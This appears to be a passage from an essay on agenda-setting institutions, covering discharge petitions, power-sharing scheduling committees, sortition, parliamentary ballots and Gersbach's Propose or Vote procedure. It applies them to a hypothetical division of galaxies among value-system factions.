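### Petitions inside an assembly

The discharge petition gives members of the US House a similar way around their leaders. Any member can file one for a bill that has been in committee for at least 30 legislative days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026). Once 218 members have signed, supporters must wait seven legislative days before giving notice, and the speaker then has two more to schedule the motion.

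Members now usually petition for a "special rule", which sets the terms of debate for a bill, rather than for the bill itself. This prevents a committee from defeating the petition by releasing the bill, and it lets members decide how long the debate lasts and which amendments are allowed. The Rules Committee normally makes those decisions, and in 2025 it barred all amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence shrinks as House limits members' power to change bills* (2026).

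Only seven discharge petitions reached 218 signatures in the 40 years before 2024, Axios' *Congress rebuilds this rare "Hail Mary" tactic into a major new weapon* (2025) reports. Eight did so between the start of 2025 and May 2026, a record for a single Congress, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026). Another petition, for a veterans' benefits bill, reached the threshold in September, as Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) reports, and one for a second bill on the Epstein files did so in November.

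Leaders often give way once a petition has enough signatures. House leaders brought the second Epstein bill to the floor themselves, using a faster procedure, and it passed by 419 votes to 4 on 1 December, according to ABC News' *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill* (2026). The bill had needed a petition to get a vote despite having that much support, which is good evidence that the leadership had been keeping it off the agenda.

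However, a petition can only force a vote in the House. Of the eight that had succeeded by May, only the first Epstein petition had led to a law, while several other bills had passed the House and stalled in the Senate. Signing can also be risky, because the names are public and leaders can see whom to pressure. The four Republicans who signed the second Epstein petition were all about to leave Congress, as ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) notes, so their leaders had little leverage over them.

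The number of successful petitions also depends on the balance between the parties. JD Supra's *Discharge Petition* (2026) says petitions tend to work only when the majority is small or divided, or its leaders are weak. In 2025 and 2026, a united minority needed only a few defectors from the majority.

A discharge petition needs a majority, so it can't help a minority get its proposal considered. In the earlier example where the Builders reached 90 units, the Preservers and Devotees could have used a petition to bring back equal thirds. But if the Builders and Preservers agreed to ignore the Devotees, the Devotees would need a lower threshold.

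### Sharing control of the schedule

A different approach is to give every party a say in the agenda. In 1963 Argentina's Chamber of Deputies created a scheduling committee, Labor Parlamentaria. It gave small and large parties equivalent representation and equal voting power over the schedule (Ferretti, 2010, *Majority Dominance or Power-Sharing*).

To see whether this worked, Ferretti checked whether each law passed from 1983 to 2002 had gone through over a party's opposition. An opposition party may vote against a bill it likes to look different from the government, so Ferretti judged parties' wishes from the committee reports their members had endorsed. The results fitted shared control, in which laws that leave the government or the main opposition worse off rarely pass.

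The arrangement was less effective when someone could bypass the committee. Argentina's president can make some laws by decree, so the opposition may let a bill through because blocking it may lead to a decree it likes even less. Ferretti found that the opposition was outvoted more often on the president's own bills, where the threat of a decree was more credible.

Shared scheduling mostly spreads the power to block changes. This protects small parties that like the existing policy but does little for those that want to change it. Giving each party equal weight also rewards splitting, as with the Devotees' two churches.

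### Choosing agenda setters by lot

Ancient Athens used a lottery to choose the people who prepared its agenda. Each year it drew 500 citizens, 50 from each of ten tribes, to serve on a council. The Assembly, which any adult male citizen could attend, could vote only on matters the Council had put before it. But it could amend the Council's proposals and tell the Council to bring a subject back.

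The Council of 500 also drew lots for its chair, who served for a single day. Nobody could serve on the Council more than twice, so it was hard for any faction to control the agenda for long. Athens excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners from the draw.

The German-speaking region of East Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months and are normally drawn by lot from people who have taken part in earlier citizens' assemblies. They choose the questions, and a new assembly of 25 to 50 randomly selected residents makes recommendations on each one. Any resident with 100 supporters can suggest a topic. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations but can reject them if it explains why. On the Democracy Levels scale, the citizens would have a high level of control over which questions are considered but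 a low level of control over the final decisions.

The British government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, but in each session a lottery gives 20 backbenchers priority for bills of their own, with debates on a limited number of Fridays. Kim Leadbeater came first in the September 2024 draw and chose to introduce a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales end their lives. The government stayed neutral, and the Commons backed the bill by 330 votes to 275 that November and by 314 to 291 the following June.

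The bill then failed in the unelected House of Lords, where a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments and time ran out (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). Another backbencher, Lauren Edwards, introduced an almost identical bill, but the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*).

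The ballot gave members a vote on a subject the government hadn't put forward. But it gave the sponsor no control over the later stages, so a small group could stop the bill without winning a vote. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* (2026) argues that the subject deserves more than the private members' bill system offers.

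### Proposers who have something to lose

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, a randomly drawn proposer can keep two-thirds of a prize. But random proposers behave much better when the options lie along a single line. *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025) reports that an earlier paper Gersbach wrote with Valkanova showed that repeated majority votes with randomly chosen agenda setters give the setters a reason to propose the Condorcet winner.

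The earlier vote on what share of the galaxies to leave untouched shows why. The Builders want 10%, the Devotees 30% and the Preservers 90%. Suppose the Builders can get either 10% or 30% adopted now, and one more round will follow with a proposer drawn at random. If they choose 30%, nothing can beat it. If they choose 10%, the final result depends on the draw:

- The Builders would leave it at 10%.
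- The Devotees would move it to 30%.
- The Preservers would move it to just under 50%, because the Devotees would still prefer that to 10%.

The average is 30% in either case. Builders who dislike big losses more than they like equally big gains will therefore choose 30% immediately.

Gersbach's own procedure, Propose or Vote, needs at most one round of voting. Each member chooses either to propose or to vote. If one person proposes, that proposal takes effect without a vote. If two or more do, a random pair of their proposals goes to a majority vote among the members who didn't propose. If nobody proposes, the procedure picks a random member's favourite option.

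Requiring proposers to give up their vote discourages extreme proposals. With the same three parties, suppose only the Devotees propose, and they choose 30%. If the Builders also proposed, the Preservers would be the only voters and would prefer 30% to anything lower. If the Preservers proposed instead, the Builders would be the only voters and would prefer 30% to anything higher. Neither can gain by proposing, so 30% takes effect.

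Gersbach proves that the procedure has such an equilibrium for any odd number of members, if everyone knows how opinions are distributed and dislikes departures from their ideal equally in both directions. With an even number, extremists may win. Suppose four members have ideals of −4, −3, 3 and 4, and the two at the ends propose their own ideals. The other two split their votes, and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. If the member at −3 also made a proposal, the only voter left would be the member at 3, who would choose 4 whenever it came up, so the member at −3 does better by continuing to vote.

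To prevent this, Gersbach adds an artificial voter whenever the number of members is even, and has all the proposals compete in a series of votes. The median member's favourite is then the only equilibrium outcome. But somebody has to choose the range that the artificial voter's ideal comes from.

The procedure could be disastrous for a pure division, which has no median. Suppose only the Builders propose, and they claim all 100 units. If the Devotees made a rival proposal, the Preservers would have the only vote, and the two proposers would outbid each other until the Preservers had everything. The Devotees would therefore gain nothing by proposing. By the same logic, neither would the Preservers, so the Builders could keep it all.

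### Too many proposals

Opening the agenda invites people to flood it. Signature requirements limit the number of initiatives, but they favour groups with money. A lottery among people avoids both problems, because writing more proposals doesn't improve anyone's chance of selection. A lottery among proposals would reward flooding, since a group that filed 90 out of 100 would have a 90% chance of winning. Either lottery would be vulnerable to digital beings who could copy themselves to get more tickets.

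The assisted dying bill shows that flooding can also happen after a bill gets priority. The British ballot limits how many bills get priority, but it didn't limit how many amendments members of the House of Lords could propose. A procedure that guarantees a proposal a hearing therefore also needs to guarantee it a final vote.

For a vote on a space charter, the rules could let each party sign one petition for a rival plan. If a petition needed signatures from a tenth of the parties, there could be at most ten rival plans. Parties whose value system had less support than that would still have to find allies.

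### Who writes the question?

Officials can still control the wording and scope of proposals when other people make them. California's attorney general writes the title and summary that voters see for an initiative. The European Commission decides whether an initiative falls within its powers before anyone can collect signatures. In East Belgium, ordinary residents choose the subjects to discuss, but only those within the region's authority are likely to lead to action. The residents taking part also depend on staff and experts to tell them what the options are.

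The special-rule petition in the US House protects its supporters better, because they choose both the bill and the terms of debate. In a space assembly, a petition to add a plan would achieve little if the convener could declare that plan outside the assembly's remit. The Preservers could collect every signature they needed and still have their plan excluded because the remit covered only how to settle the galaxies.

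### Who sets the rules for setting the agenda?

Each of these devices needs rules, and whoever can change the rules can weaken it. In USC Today's *California ballot measures*, Matsusaka said that legislatures had passed many more laws weakening direct democracy than laws helping it. For example, a legislature could raise the signature requirement until no initiatives qualified.

In 2025 some US House members used a discharge petition to try to change the chamber's rules so that new parents could vote by proxy. They got the 218 signatures they needed, but the House set the measure aside in favour of a more limited arrangement. Speaker Mike Johnson also briefly suggested making petitions harder to use. The Fulcrum describes this as a paradox, because reforming the rules requires the consent of the leaders whom the rules protect. A determined majority could override those leaders, but only after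 getting the reform onto the agenda.

Even a right in a statute may not be safe. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from federal agencies. The House majority has adopted an order requiring the committee's chair to be one of the seven, which would give the majority a veto over these requests. Just Security doubts that the order can change agencies' legal duty to respond, but says it discourages them from answering.

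A further rule about who may change the rules only raises the same question about that rule. Eventually, some group has to accept a rule it has no power over or choose to limit its own power. Argentina's ruling party chose to limit its power in 1963. Ferretti argues that the party gave minorities rights because it wasn't sure of keeping its majority and might later need those rights itself. The rules outlasted the circumstances that produced them by nearly five decades.

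One option is to adopt agenda-setting rules for space before anyone knows who will be strongest, and to require broad consent to change them. But rules that are hard to change also preserve any mistakes in them. The founding group must still decide whose consent counts, so uncertainty about who will hold power protects only the value systems whose adherents could plausibly hold it.

### A division that happens once

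A right to add a rival plan could work well in a single vote, even without a second chance. In the earlier charter example, it would let the median party's 50% plan defeat the coalition's 100% plan. But this requires a median. In a pure division, which has none, the outcome might still depend on who filed last or on the order of votes.

A single lottery can also work, but it needs to select many more people. If each member is drawn at random from the population, a view held by one person in 100 has a 0.7% chance of being absent from a body of 500 and a 79% chance of being absent from a body of 24. Ten separate draws of 24 would reduce that to 9%, so a small council like East Belgium's makes more sense when its membership keeps changing. Being present may still not be enough, because if the council chose its agenda by majority vote, a lone Devotee would need the others' support.

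Other devices work only if there will be later decisions. Argentina's parties had reason to respect one another's rights because they might change places, but a party that had permanently secured most of the galaxies would have no such reason. A legislature can use what it learns about voters from a failed initiative only if it will decide again. In June 2025 the Commons voted for assisted dying by a majority of 23, and fifteen months later it voted against it by a majority of 16. Parliament can return to the question, but if either vote had launched probes that nobody could recall, the outcome would have been permanent and would have depended on when the vote was held.
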